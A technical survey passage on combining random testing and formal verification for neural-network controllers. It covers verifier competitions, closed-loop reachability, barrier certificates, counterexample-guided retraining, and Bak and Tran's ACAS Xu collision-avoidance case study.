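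A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, and gives up if neither works. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Some of both gaps arose because it entered fewer benchmarks. Even so, following gradients was enough to find most of the counterexamples that any tool found, whereas most of the proofs seem to have required branching.

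The organisers run the network themselves on every submitted counterexample. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. Earlier editions allowed small deviations, so an input just outside X could count as a violation even when another tool had correctly proved the property. A counterexample whose output misses the forbidden set by at most 0.0001 still earns points, because programs round differently, but it can't overturn another tool's proof.

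Most of the competition's networks are not controllers, but Marzari and colleagues compare run times on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The tasks include CartPole, a simulated moon landing and an aircraft formation task, and each check tests whether sensor noise around a given state could lead to the wrong action. On an ACAS Xu property, many tools took about the same time. On the other controllers, tools based on bound propagation were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of checks grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, another bound-based tool, scaled best.

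The comparison covers only fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed list of actions. Each check also covers only a small region set by the sensor noise, where few ReLUs are likely to be unstable. This probably favours bound propagation, so the ranking may not hold for a property that covers the whole state space.

### From one decision to a whole run

The usual method for a closed-loop property is forward reachability. The verifier uses a model of the system the controller steers to compute a set that contains all possible next states, then repeats the computation from that set.

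Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, do this for ACAS Xu with two aircraft at the same altitude. The intruder enters a sensor range of 8,000 feet, and the controller chooses a new turn command every second:

1. Take a box of possible states together with the current command.
2. Compute one box that contains every state the aircraft can pass through in the next second, and a smaller one for the end of that second.
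3. Select the network that belongs to the current command, and bound its five scores over the starting box.
4. Keep every command that could have the lowest score, pair each with the end box, and repeat.

If no box touches the 500-foot collision circle during the 20 seconds covered, no run can reach a collision in that time. Step 2 covers the whole second because an intruder could enter and leave the circle between two checks made only at whole seconds. The aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, so a head-on intruder crosses the circle's 1,000-foot width in 0.77 seconds.

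Another approach is to divide the state space into cells in advance. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), a network verifier finds which advisories the controller can give at one or more points in each cell. The analysis then treats each of these advisories as possible throughout the cell and tracks which cells are reachable from one second to the next.

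For a simplified system that advises climbs and descents, this took 653,600 cells, 52.5 million queries to the verifier and 5.5 hours of processor time. A system that advises turns needed 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours. If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, the proof covers all later time. In the climb-and-descend system, this happened 29 seconds after the aircraft lost horizontal separation.

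### How errors build up

The excess that each step passes on to the next can grow even when the real system is settling down. Another illustrative system has one state s. Its controller chooses the action −0.5·s, and the next state is s plus the action, so the distance from 0 halves at each step. Starting from anywhere in [−1, 1], the system is within 0.016 of 0 after six steps.

A verifier with interval bounds computes that s lies in [−1, 1] and the action in [−0.5, 0.5]. It adds the two ranges and gets [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, because the intervals don't record that the action always opposes the state. The computed range grows by half at every step and reaches about ±11.4 after six. If states beyond ±10 are forbidden, the verifier reports a spurious violation, even though the system never leaves its starting range.

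Julian and Kochenderfer had this problem when they gave both aircraft in the turning system the same speed. The over-approximation let the intruder come closer than it really could and, over many steps, collide, so they could not conclude anything about the real system from this result.

Smaller cells reduce the error but increase the number of queries. Preserving the link between state and action also reduces the error. In the example, a linear bound keeps the action as −0.5·s, so the next state is exactly 0.5·s and the error disappears. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN to the closed loop, preserves this link in harder systems by combining linear bounds on the controller with Taylor models of the system it steers. Taylor models are polynomials with an explicit error range.

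*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this tool and three others that took part in a closed-loop comparison with 12 benchmarks. The starting sets can be very small. In a cruise-control benchmark, the starting speeds of the two cars vary by only 0.2 around values of about 30 and 32, and the property covers 5 seconds, or 50 decisions. CROWN-Reach splits the starting set further when its bounds are too loose.

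### Searching backward, and proofs without a horizon

A verifier can also start from the forbidden states and work backward. For each action, it computes the states from which that action leads into the forbidden set, and keeps those in which the controller chooses that action. It adds these states to the set and repeats the process until the set includes a starting state or stops growing. In the example with forbidden states beyond ±10, the state one step earlier would have to be beyond ±20, and the one before that beyond ±40, so no run from [−1, 1] can reach a forbidden state.

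Bak and Tran found their ACAS Xu collisions this way. The search can ignore runs that never come near danger, but it may examine many dangerous states that no run from the starting set reaches. It also produces spurious counterexamples if its sets are larger than the real ones.

Barrier certificates avoid following runs altogether. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, define one as a function B of the state that meets three conditions for some λ above 0 and at most 1:

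- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s;
- B(s) > 0 for every forbidden state s;
- B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ)·B(s) for every state s, where s′ is the next state.

If B is at most 0 now, the last condition keeps it at most 0 after the next step, and so after every later step. A run that starts with B at most 0 can therefore never enter a forbidden state. In the example, B(s) = |s| − 2 works with λ = 0.5. It is at most −1 on the starting range and above 8 on the forbidden states, and the last condition holds because 0.5·|s| − 2 is always less than 0.5·|s| − 1.

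The proof holds for any length of time, and no error builds up from step to step. By contrast, Zhi and colleagues cite earlier work in which checking just 7 steps took up to 50 minutes. Finding B is the hard part. Researchers often train a second neural network for this, and a verifier must then check the conditions for every state. If nobody finds a suitable B, the controller may still be safe.

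### Limits on what a verifier can decide

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-hard. Roughly, a method that solved every case quickly would also solve thousands of famous hard problems quickly, and nobody has found such a method. One of the competition benchmarks shows the connection by turning logical formulas into networks. For inputs that are 0 or 1, a condition such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true" can be written as

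1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Further ReLUs detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so that a solver can't cheat with half-true values. The network then has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula, which is a classic hard problem.

This result concerns the worst case. Many trained controllers are much easier to verify, but hard cases do occur in practice. In another benchmark, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness checks of image classifiers. It timed out on 5 percent overall and 14 percent for the hardest network. These networks had been trained with a method meant to make certification easier.

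Clavière and colleagues point out that the safety of the closed loop is undecidable if the steered system has non-linear dynamics, whatever the controller. No program can determine it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. The same is true of hybrid systems in general, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. A sound verifier can still prove many such systems safe, but it must leave some cases undecided.

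A closed-loop proof also covers only the behaviour that its model allows. For example, immrax, one of the four tools in the ARCH comparison, lets the controller update continuously, although the benchmarks specify updates at fixed intervals, so it analyses a slightly different system. Random testing in a simulator is also limited by its model, but a verifier needs the system's equations as well, or at least guaranteed bounds on their output.

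Choosing these bounds is difficult because a verifier treats an unlikely sequence of events the same as a common one. Julian and Kochenderfer did not expect to prove safety under the full range of accelerations used to design their climb-and-descend system, so they started with a narrower range and widened it. They could prove safety when they assumed that the pilot's acceleration stayed within 5 feet per second squared of the nominal value. When they widened this limit to 6, the analysis reached a near collision, though it may have been spurious.

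The original proof for the turning system assumed exact turn rates and an intruder flying straight, and it failed when these assumptions were relaxed slightly. Networks retrained to give earlier warnings tolerated turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. If the intruder can manoeuvre as well as the controlled aircraft, the method can't prove safety, because the model then includes an intruder that chases the aircraft until they collide.

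They also let the pilot of the climb-and-descend system respond up to three seconds late. The analysis then reached many near collisions, in which the controller kept reversing its advisory while the pilot was still following the previous one. After they added a rule against repeated reversals, the proof succeeded.

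## Ways of combining testing and verification

Random testing and verification have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both on the same controller. The four main ways of combining them differ in which method runs first and what it passes to the other.

### Searching first, then verifying

The simplest way is to search cheaply for a counterexample and call the verifier only if the search fails. The procedure takes a controller, a set of allowed inputs and a safety property, and it returns a counterexample, a proof or "inconclusive". Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the usual order of steps for α,β-CROWN on control problems:

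1. Search for a counterexample by projected gradient descent from a large batch of starting inputs. If the search finds one, stop.
2. Otherwise, bound the outputs once over the whole input set. If the bounds rule out a violation, stop with a proof.
3. Otherwise, run branch and bound, and repeat the gradient search inside the smaller regions.
4. If time runs out first, stop with "inconclusive".

Projected gradient descent needs a margin, a number that measures how far an input is from violating the property. For the one-input controller, the margin is 1 − u(x), and a negative margin means a violation. At each step, the search computes the slope of the margin at the current input and moves the input in the direction that lowers the margin. If this takes the input outside the allowed set, the search projects it back to the nearest allowed point.

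A search that starts at x = 0.7001, where the output is 0.4, reaches 0.7003 in two steps of 0.0001. The output there is 1.2, which violates the property. With steps of 0.01, the first step would land at 0.7101, where the output is flat, so the search would be stuck.

Following the slope cannot move most starting inputs, because the slope is zero outside [0.7, 0.701]. A random start lands in that interval with probability 0.001, so 1,000 random starts all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, compared with 0.61 for 1,000 ordinary random tests missing the violation. Following the slope helps only because it doubles the width of the interval that a random input must hit, and each start that moves requires several runs of the network.

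Controllers that choose from a list of actions cause a similar problem. A small change in the input usually leaves the choice unchanged, so the slope of the chosen action is zero almost everywhere. The search has to use the slopes of the scores that determine the choice instead.

Repeating the search during branch and bound helps with flat regions. If the verifier halves the range [0, 1] ten times, the piece that contains the peak runs from about 0.7002 to 0.7012. The slope is nonzero on 82 percent of that piece, so a single random start there would probably succeed.

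If a gradient search from 1,000 random starts finds no violation, the violation rate is at most 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, the same bound that 1,000 ordinary random tests would give. The steps taken from each start don't lower this bound. If the verifier then produces a proof, no allowed input causes a violation. If it returns "inconclusive", the tester knows only the search result and that any regions that branch and bound has already closed are safe.

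Suppose the search takes s seconds and finds a counterexample with probability h, and the verifier takes v seconds. Searching first, and running the verifier only if the search fails, takes s + (1 − h)·v seconds on average, which is less than v whenever s < h·v. A 10-second search before a 1,000-second verification therefore saves time on average if it succeeds in more than 1 percent of cases. On unsafe networks the success rate is probably much higher, since gradient search alone found most of the counterexamples in the 2026 competition.

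Extending the search is less useful. In the one-input example, another 1,000 starts would lower the probability of missing the interval from 0.37 to 0.14, while an exact verifier has to check only four pieces. A reasonable default is therefore a short search with varied starts and step sizes, followed by a long verification run.

### Replaying what the verifier reports

If the verifier over-approximates, the order can be reversed, so that a test checks each violation the verifier reports. The general loop is known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. An abstraction here is an over-approximation of the closed loop. The loop takes a controller, a model of the system it steers, a safety property and a coarse first abstraction:

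1. Compute the reachable set of the abstraction.
2. If it contains no forbidden state, stop with a proof.
3. Otherwise, pick a path through the abstraction that leads to a forbidden state, and a concrete starting state for it.
4. Run the real controller and system from that state. If the run enters a forbidden state, stop with a real counterexample.
5. If the run stays safe, make the abstraction finer where the path and the run differ, and go back to step 1.
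6. If time runs out, stop without a decision.

In the earlier example, the state s halves at each step, but interval bounds starting from [−1, 1] went past the limit of ±10 at the sixth step. Suppose the verifier reports a counterexample that starts at s = 1. The replay ends near 0.016, so the counterexample is spurious. The verifier then refines its analysis by splitting the starting range into [−1, 0] and [0, 1]. From either half, the bounds reach only about ±5.7 by the sixth step, which proves the property for those six steps.

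Longer periods need many more pieces. Two pieces are enough for seven steps, four for nine and eight for ten, but 20 steps need 512. With linear bounds, one piece is enough for any number of steps. So a safe replay shows that the abstraction allowed something the real system did not do, but it doesn't show which refinement will remove the error with little computation.

A replay can also leave open whether a report is spurious. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues) uses a verifier that reports whole boxes of states. Checking whether the system can really reach a bad state inside such a box would require the exact starting state that leads to it, which is known only to lie somewhere in another box. If a replay from one point in the starting box stays safe, another point might still fail. A tester can try several points or run a gradient search within the starting box, and then refine the abstraction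 even if every replay is safe. Refining a sound abstraction never makes a later proof wrong, so an unnecessary refinement only wastes time.

Like Bak and Tran's replays of suspected aircraft collisions, each replay should use the original system and not the verifier's simplified model of it.

If the loop ends at step 2, no run of the modelled system reaches a forbidden state within the period covered. If time runs out first, the question remains open, however many replays were safe. The replays are useful tests because they start from suspicious states, but the 3/n bound doesn't apply to them because those states weren't drawn at random.

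One replay usually takes far less computation than one pass of the verifier, so replaying every reported path makes sense. Most of the computation then goes to refinement, where the main choice is between more pieces and tighter bounds on each piece. If one or two rounds of splitting barely extend the proof, tighter bounds will probably help more, especially with many state variables, since halving the ranges of six variables turns one piece into 64.

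### Using verification to choose the tests

Even an unfinished verification can make random testing more efficient, because nobody needs to test the regions that it has already proved safe. Suppose the verifier has closed part of the input set and a share r is still open. The tester draws n inputs from the open part, and all pass. The violation rate within the open part is then at most about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so the violation rate over all allowed inputs is at most

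r·3/n.

If the verifier leaves 1 percent of the inputs undecided, 1,000 passing tests on those inputs give a bound of 0.003 percent on the overall failure rate. Without the verifier, the same bound would take 100,000 passing tests.

For the one-input controller, linear bounds prove [0, 0.69] and [0.71, 1] safe in one pass each. A random test between 0.69 and 0.71 hits the violation with probability 0.025, so 119 tests give a 95 percent chance of finding it. That is about half the 234 tests that importance sampling needed, because the tester can skip the intervals already proved safe.

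*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this idea to sequences of decisions. It searches for failures in hand-written control programs, not learned controllers. These programs branch on conditions such as "if the speed is above 80". A program with k branches that runs for H steps has up to kᴴ possible sequences of branches. The paper's car-engine program has four branches and runs for ten steps, so it has up to about a million.

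The method takes the program, a neural network that imitates the physical system (with a known limit on its error), and a safety property. It first computes the range of control signals that each branch can produce. It then builds sequences of branches one branch at a time and bounds a safety score over all the runs that follow each partial sequence. If the lower bound is above zero, every continuation is safe, and the method discards them all at once. It also discards branches that the system can't reach. It passes the rest to S-TaLiRo, a falsification program that uses randomised optimisation to look for a real violation.

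Tsujio and colleagues compared this with other methods on the engine and a water tank, with up to ten steps and a limit of three hours per run. They report that it speeds up the search by up to 98.27 percent. If that is the share of time saved, the search was up to 58 times as fast. S-TaLiRo without guidance ran out of time before finding any violation that needs a long sequence of branches.

The method's speed depends on tight bounds. It uses networks built from a special kind of polynomial that is easy to bound. When Tsujio and colleagues used ReLU networks instead, the bounds were so loose that almost every sequence remained uncertain, so the method discarded almost nothing and also ran out of time.

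One run on the engine program took 17 minutes and found no violation. It discarded nearly all sequences as safe and searched the few uncertain ones. The discarded sequences are proven safe if the limit on the network's error is correct, but the optimiser may have missed a violation among the others. For this reason, Tsujio and colleagues call their method "sound but not complete".

Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, also let a verifier guide a search, but their verifier can't prove anything about the real system. They tested controllers for two navigation tasks, called Maze and Navigation2, and for a simulated insulin treatment. The method takes a controller and a set of recorded runs:

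1. Group similar recorded states, and connect the groups in a graph according to how the controller moved between them. A program called CAPS does this.
2. Mark each group as safe or unsafe with a "risk critic", a network trained to estimate how much unsafe behaviour will follow from a state.
3. Use Storm, a model checker for systems with random behaviour, to check whether the controller reaches its goal without entering an unsafe group, with at least a required probability.
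4. If Storm finds no violation, start new rollouts from the recorded states with the highest risk. Where a state looks too similar to the recorded data, shift it towards states for which the controller's own estimate of its return is poor.
5. Report a violation when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, and stop after 100 rollouts.

In their experiments, Le and colleagues ran the search even when Storm had found violations. Storm found between 5 and 11 per task, while the search found 94 in Maze and 86 in Navigation2. The search's first rollout produced a violation in every task.

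The search starts from the riskiest states, so these counts don't estimate how often the controllers fail in use. The counts also depend on the risk critic, which flags violations in place of a direct collision check, so some may be false alarms. The controller might also never reach some of the shifted states in its own runs.

Storm's results depend heavily on how the first step groups the states. With k-means, a standard clustering method, Storm found two violations in Navigation2 and none in the other tasks. In Navigation2, the k-means groups preserved the controller's action in 60 percent of cases, compared with 83 percent for CAPS. In the insulin task, even CAPS preserved it in only 37 percent, so the graph often misrepresented what the controller does.

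A second experiment gives the clearest evidence of what Storm misses. Le and colleagues added a shield, which switches to a more cautious controller when the estimated risk is high. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in Maze and 57 in Navigation2. Storm's failure to find a violation is therefore evidence about the graph, but only weak evidence about the controller. Storm can also report a violation that no real run would produce, because a path through the graph may join the start of one recorded run to the end of another. Its counterexamples therefore need to be replayed too.

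Le and colleagues prove that their method as a whole misses an existing violation with probability at most δ. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a group marked as high-risk.
- The risk critic is accurate to within a fixed error for every state and action.
- The method recognises states unlike the recorded data, with a failure probability of at most δ.

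The first assumption is hard to accept, since Le and colleagues run the search because the graph may lack critical transitions. The second requires accuracy on every state, which testing can't establish for a neural network. The proof also assumes that the search will find any unsafe run in an unfamiliar region, although it has only 100 rollouts. If the method finds no unsafe run, the result is best read as a failed search.

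When the verifier does prove regions safe, verification is worth continuing as long as spending 1 percent of the remaining time on it shrinks the open region by more than 1 percent. This is because both the bound and the chance of finding a violation depend on n/r, the number of tests relative to the size of the open region. Further verification lowers r, but it also lowers n by leaving less time for tests.

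For example, suppose ten hours remain and one more hour of verification would halve the open region. Using the hour for verification leaves time for 10 percent fewer tests, but n/r rises by 80 percent. If that hour would close only 5 percent of the open region, n/r would fall, and it would be better to start testing.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Developers usually want a safe controller, not just proof that the current one is unsafe. They can retrain the controller on the counterexamples and verify it again, repeating until the verifier finds no more counterexamples.

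Jin and colleagues do this in a way that also makes verification easier. They divide the state space into boxes and train a network that receives the limits of the current box instead of the exact state. The controller therefore takes the same action everywhere in a box. Their loop takes the system's equations, a set of properties and a coarse division into boxes:

1. Train the controller on the current boxes.
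2. For each box the system can reach, compute a range that contains every possible next state, and connect the box to all boxes that this range overlaps.
3. Check the properties on the resulting graph. If they all hold, stop with a verified controller.
4. Otherwise, split the boxes in which a property fails, and go back to step 1.

Le and colleagues' graph includes only recorded transitions, whereas this one includes every transition the equations allow. It may also include impossible transitions, so some counterexamples may be spurious. Jin and colleagues can't easily replay the counterexamples, so they split the boxes in all of them. This requires extra rounds of training, but the smaller boxes remove spurious counterexamples and let the controller choose its actions more precisely.

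To limit the number of boxes, the method splits them only along the variables that appear in the property. In one task, a car must reach the top of a hill, and the property concerns only the car's position. If the property fails in the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02, the method halves the range of positions and leaves the range of speeds unchanged.

They tried the loop on 16 combinations of network and property from six control tasks. All 16 passed verification, and simulation found no violations. They also trained controllers conventionally for the same 16 cases. Verisig 2.0, a verifier based on reachable sets, proved eight of these safe, could not decide two, and did not support the properties in the other six. Simulation found violations in three of the eight unproved cases, including both undecided ones. The comparison shows that controllers trained on boxes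 are easier to verify, but it doesn't show that half of the conventional controllers were unsafe.

Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, keep the controller fixed and retrain a safety certificate for it. The certificate is a neural network V, and the states with V(x) ≤ 0 form its certified region. As with a barrier certificate, every state in this region must be safe, and the next state must also lie in the region. A counterexample is a state at which one of these conditions fails. The loop works like this:

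1. Train a first version of V.
2. Sample states, check the conditions at each, and fit an ensemble of decision trees that predicts where they fail. The trees yield boxes that probably contain failures.
3. Draw new states from these boxes, keep those at which a condition really fails, and retrain V on them.
4. After a set number of rounds without a new failure, call an exact verifier. If it proves the conditions, stop with a certificate. If it returns a counterexample, add it to the training data and continue.
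5. Stop without a certificate when the maximum number of rounds is over.

Earlier work used projected gradient search instead of the boxes. Clement and colleagues argue that this wastes time because the search covers only the area near its current points. When it misses a failure elsewhere, the program treats V as ready and calls the verifier too early. The verifier finds the failure, training resumes, and the cycle may repeat many times.

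They compared the two methods on five tasks, with three random seeds each and a limit of 150 minutes. The last two columns give the share of truly safe states that lie in the certified region, as estimated by simulation.

| Task | Time with gradient search (s) | Time with boxes (s) | Share certified, gradient search | Share certified, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 219 | 108 | 96.9% | 97.4% |
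| Unicycle | 5,793 | 1,287 | 94.3% | 94.6% |
| Cart Pole | 8,326 | 1,970 | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Robot Arm | 7,955 | 1,732 | 49.0% | 69.9% |
| RoboRacer (small racing car) | no certificate | 1,729 | none | 61.6% |

The boxes were faster than gradient search on every task, though on some tasks the gradient search times varied so much between seeds that the exact ratios mean little. On Cart Pole, where the failures have curved boundaries that boxes fit badly, the certified region was slightly smaller with boxes. In a separate comparison, plain random sampling was enough for the pendulum, but on the robot arm it led to no certificate within 5,000 rounds, while the boxes led to one after about 2,100.

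The share of states certified matters because a certificate can pass verification even if it covers very few of them. If V were positive everywhere, the certified region would be empty, so no state in it could violate the conditions. The proof is also about a neural network that imitates the system, so it applies to the real system only where the imitation is accurate enough.

A controller must choose an action in every state it meets, so it can't avoid its failures by covering fewer states. This makes retraining it riskier, because the same weights determine its actions in many states, and a change that corrects one action may make others worse.

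This can happen with the one-input controller. Suppose the property also forbids outputs below −1, which the original controller never produces. Halving the weight of the first ReLU from 4000 to 2000 lowers the peak at x = 0.7005 from 2 to 1, which removes the original violation on 0.05 percent of the inputs. But the three ReLUs no longer cancel above 0.701. The output is now below −1 for every x above about 0.7008, or 29.9 percent of the inputs, and reaches −600 at x = 1.

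New failures can also arise in the closed loop. If the controller acts differently in one state, the system moves on to different states, which training may never have covered.

Mixing safe examples into the retraining data reduces these side effects. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), a comparison of repair methods, includes loops that fine-tune the controller on its failures together with safe transitions from the original controller, then verify it again, repeating until the first proof. In the one-input example, a single safe example at x = 0.9 would expose the problem, but a new failure in a narrow interval between the examples would remain. In one set of training runs from this comparison, some controllers lost much of their reward, and none passed every safety test.

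The comparison also includes REASSURE, which leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network for the unsafe region. This changed the controller less, but the verifier doesn't support networks with such patches, so the repaired controller had no proof of safety in the closed loop.

If the loop ends with a proof, the proof covers the final version of the controller or certificate, however many earlier versions failed. Repeated sampling lacks this advantage, because each new round gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass by luck. If the loop ends only because a search found nothing, the evidence is weaker than the same result for a controller that had not been retrained, because retraining removes the failures that this search can find and may leave the ones it can't. Reaching a time limit without a proof is no evidence of safety. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis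 of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which describes a similar loop for barrier certificates, counts this outcome as a failure.

Most rounds should therefore rely on searches that need little compute, and the developer should call the verifier only when varied searches stop finding failures. Clement and colleagues' results suggest that a broader search is worth the extra compute because it prevents premature verifier calls. The developer should also reserve enough time for one full verification at the end and keep the last version that passed, since any later change to the weights invalidates its proof.

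## Simulation against verification on an aircraft collision-avoidance controller

In their 2022 study of the early ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran applied random testing and formal verification to the same closed loop, with the same aircraft model and definition of a collision. Other researchers had already tested very similar networks in millions of simulated encounters, and the networks did about as well as the table they replaced.

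### The networks and their record in simulation

ACAS Xu's table of advisory scores originally took up hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers reduced it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states, but at 2 gigabytes it was still too large for older avionics computers, which need it to be under about 120 megabytes. In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a single network with about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores. They then simulated more than 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and weighted each by how likely it is to occur. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network and 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table.

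The single network was 50 times slower than the table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore split it into 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set had a near-collision probability of 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, 25 percent higher than the table's 1.472 × 10⁻⁴. Two changes to the training lowered the probability to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴. If every encounter counted equally, that would be about 21 fewer near collisions than with the table, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

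Bak and Tran analysed networks with 50 units per layer instead of the 45 in the 2018 paper, so these figures describe networks similar, but not identical, to theirs.

None of the probabilities is zero, so everyone knew that aircraft using the system could collide. But the simulations could not show whether a collision was due to noisy sensors, a manoeuvring aircraft or the network itself.

### Searching backward from a collision

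Bak and Tran removed every source of error except the networks. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance, an intruder that flies straight, constant speeds for both aircraft, and a controlled aircraft that turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The controlled aircraft flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at 0 to 1,200, the ranges for which the networks were designed.

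They treated two cases separately. In level flight, both aircraft stay at the same altitude. In converging flight, the vertical gap shrinks, and a timer counts down the seconds until it closes. In this case, a collision requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet of each other horizontally when the timer reaches zero.

Once the advisory is fixed, one second of flight is a linear operation, which a program can reverse exactly. The difficulty is that the advisory depends on a neural network. Because Bak and Tran round each state first, the network has only finitely many possible inputs in any region, and the program can simply run it on all of them:

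1. Divide all collision states into cells. The first grid was 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Together with the five possible last advisories and the two flight cases, this gave 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the exact set of states one second earlier, given the last advisory.
3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that set, and keep the states in which they really do issue that advisory.
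4. If a kept state lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, a run from a permitted start ends in a collision. If no states are left, the cell is safe. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the kept states.
5. Replay any collision on the original networks, without rounding. If the replay is safe, halve one of the grid widths and search again.

The method works for networks of any size or type because it only runs them. It suits controllers with few inputs, since every additional input multiplies the number of rounded states.

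On the first grid, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute on a cloud server with 128 virtual CPUs. The collisions also happened in the replays, so showing that the original system was unsafe did not require a finer grid.

### A turn into the intruder's path

The most worrying case is a tail chase. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, almost directly behind the controlled aircraft, and flies at 1,100 feet per second, while the controlled aircraft flies at 114 feet per second. If the controlled aircraft kept flying straight, the two would pass more than 4,200 feet apart.

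For the first seven seconds, the advisory is "clear of conflict". Then, when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the networks advise a right turn. They keep advising right turns for 54 seconds. By then the aircraft has turned almost 90 degrees and is 254 feet from the intruder.

Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of a collision-avoidance system can hide this kind of failure. It compares the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations, so a system that prevents many near collisions gets a good score even if it causes a few new ones.

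In another case, Bak and Tran think the networks probably fail because of a jump in the input for the intruder's direction. The intruder flies at 390.1 feet per second and the controlled aircraft at 110.8, both at the same altitude. The networks advise a left turn for 86 seconds, until the intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft. The direction input runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so it jumps from −179 to 179, although the true direction has changed by little more than a degree. At the same moment, the networks switch to advising a strong right turn, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are 471 feet apart.

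### Where the proof succeeded

Since many of the unsafe runs had a slow controlled aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast controlled aircraft only. The proof succeeded for speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with the grid spacing halved in position and speed. It required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes.

At speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was safe in level flight but not in converging flight. After refining the grid, Bak and Tran found a real collision at 964.1 feet per second. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when the timer reaches zero, just under the 500-foot limit that defines a collision.

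The proof for the faster speeds covers only the rounded system. The original networks receive slightly different inputs, and near the boundary between two advisories a small difference can change which turn they advise. An operator could make the proof apply by flying with the rounding in place, though control would be slightly worse. Bak and Tran suggest this might help with certification.

The proof also checks separation only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each cross the 1,000-foot width of the collision circle in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. This gap is probably smaller than it sounds, because the analysis covers all starting positions, and starting a little closer or farther away shifts when the checks fall. But it also shifts when the networks decide, so it doesn't close the gap completely.

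Bak and Tran also tried the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer used for their turning system, 200 feet per second for the controlled aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Their method proved the rounded ACAS Xu safe in 60.6 seconds. That is at most about 2.2 processor-hours on 128 virtual CPUs, compared with Julian and Kochenderfer's 227 for networks half as wide. Rounding probably accounts for much of the difference, because the earlier method had to bound the network over whole cells. These speeds also make safety easier to achieve, because the intruder is slower than the aircraft trying to avoid it.

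### The same system under random testing

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran random simulations under the same ideal conditions. Each run started with the aircraft between 60,760 and 63,160 feet apart, with directions and speeds drawn uniformly from their full ranges. In converging flight, they also drew the timer's starting value from 25 to 160 seconds. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for each flight case, 300 million in all.

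In level flight, a batch contained 17.07 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 runs. At that rate, roughly 263,000 runs would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one collision.

In converging flight, the 100 batches contained only seven collisions in total, an average of 0.07 per batch, or one in about 21 million runs. At that rate, a single batch has about a 7 percent chance of containing a collision, and a 95 percent chance of finding one takes about 64 million runs. Because this estimate is based on only seven collisions, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about 31 to 160 million.

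A tester who ran only one batch in converging flight would most likely see no collisions and report an upper bound of 2 in a million on the collision rate. That bound would be correct but about 40 times the rate estimated from all 100 batches.

The two methods also found different kinds of collisions. In the random simulations, the typical collision in level flight involved a slow controlled aircraft, at 133 feet per second on average, and a fast intruder, at 998. (One sentence in the paper has the two the wrong way round.) The backward search found collisions at much less extreme combinations of speed:

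| Flight case | Speed in a collision | Limit reached by 150 million simulations (ft/s) | Found by backward search (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | fastest controlled aircraft | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Level | slowest intruder | 927.6 | 390.1 |
| Converging | fastest controlled aircraft | 343.0 | 964.1 |

The slow intruder is the most informative of these because the backward search found a failure at 266 miles per hour, an ordinary speed for an aircraft. An intruder at 927.6 feet per second is flying at about 630 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise. Someone who looked only at the simulated collisions in level flight could conclude that the system fails only against exceptionally fast intruders.

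The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because 343.0 is the highest speed among only seven collisions. With more collisions, sampling would probably have reached higher speeds there too.

### How fair the comparison is

Bak and Tran did not match the computing time of the two methods. They don't report how long the simulations took, or how long the backward search took on the finer grids that led to the collision at 964.1 feet per second.

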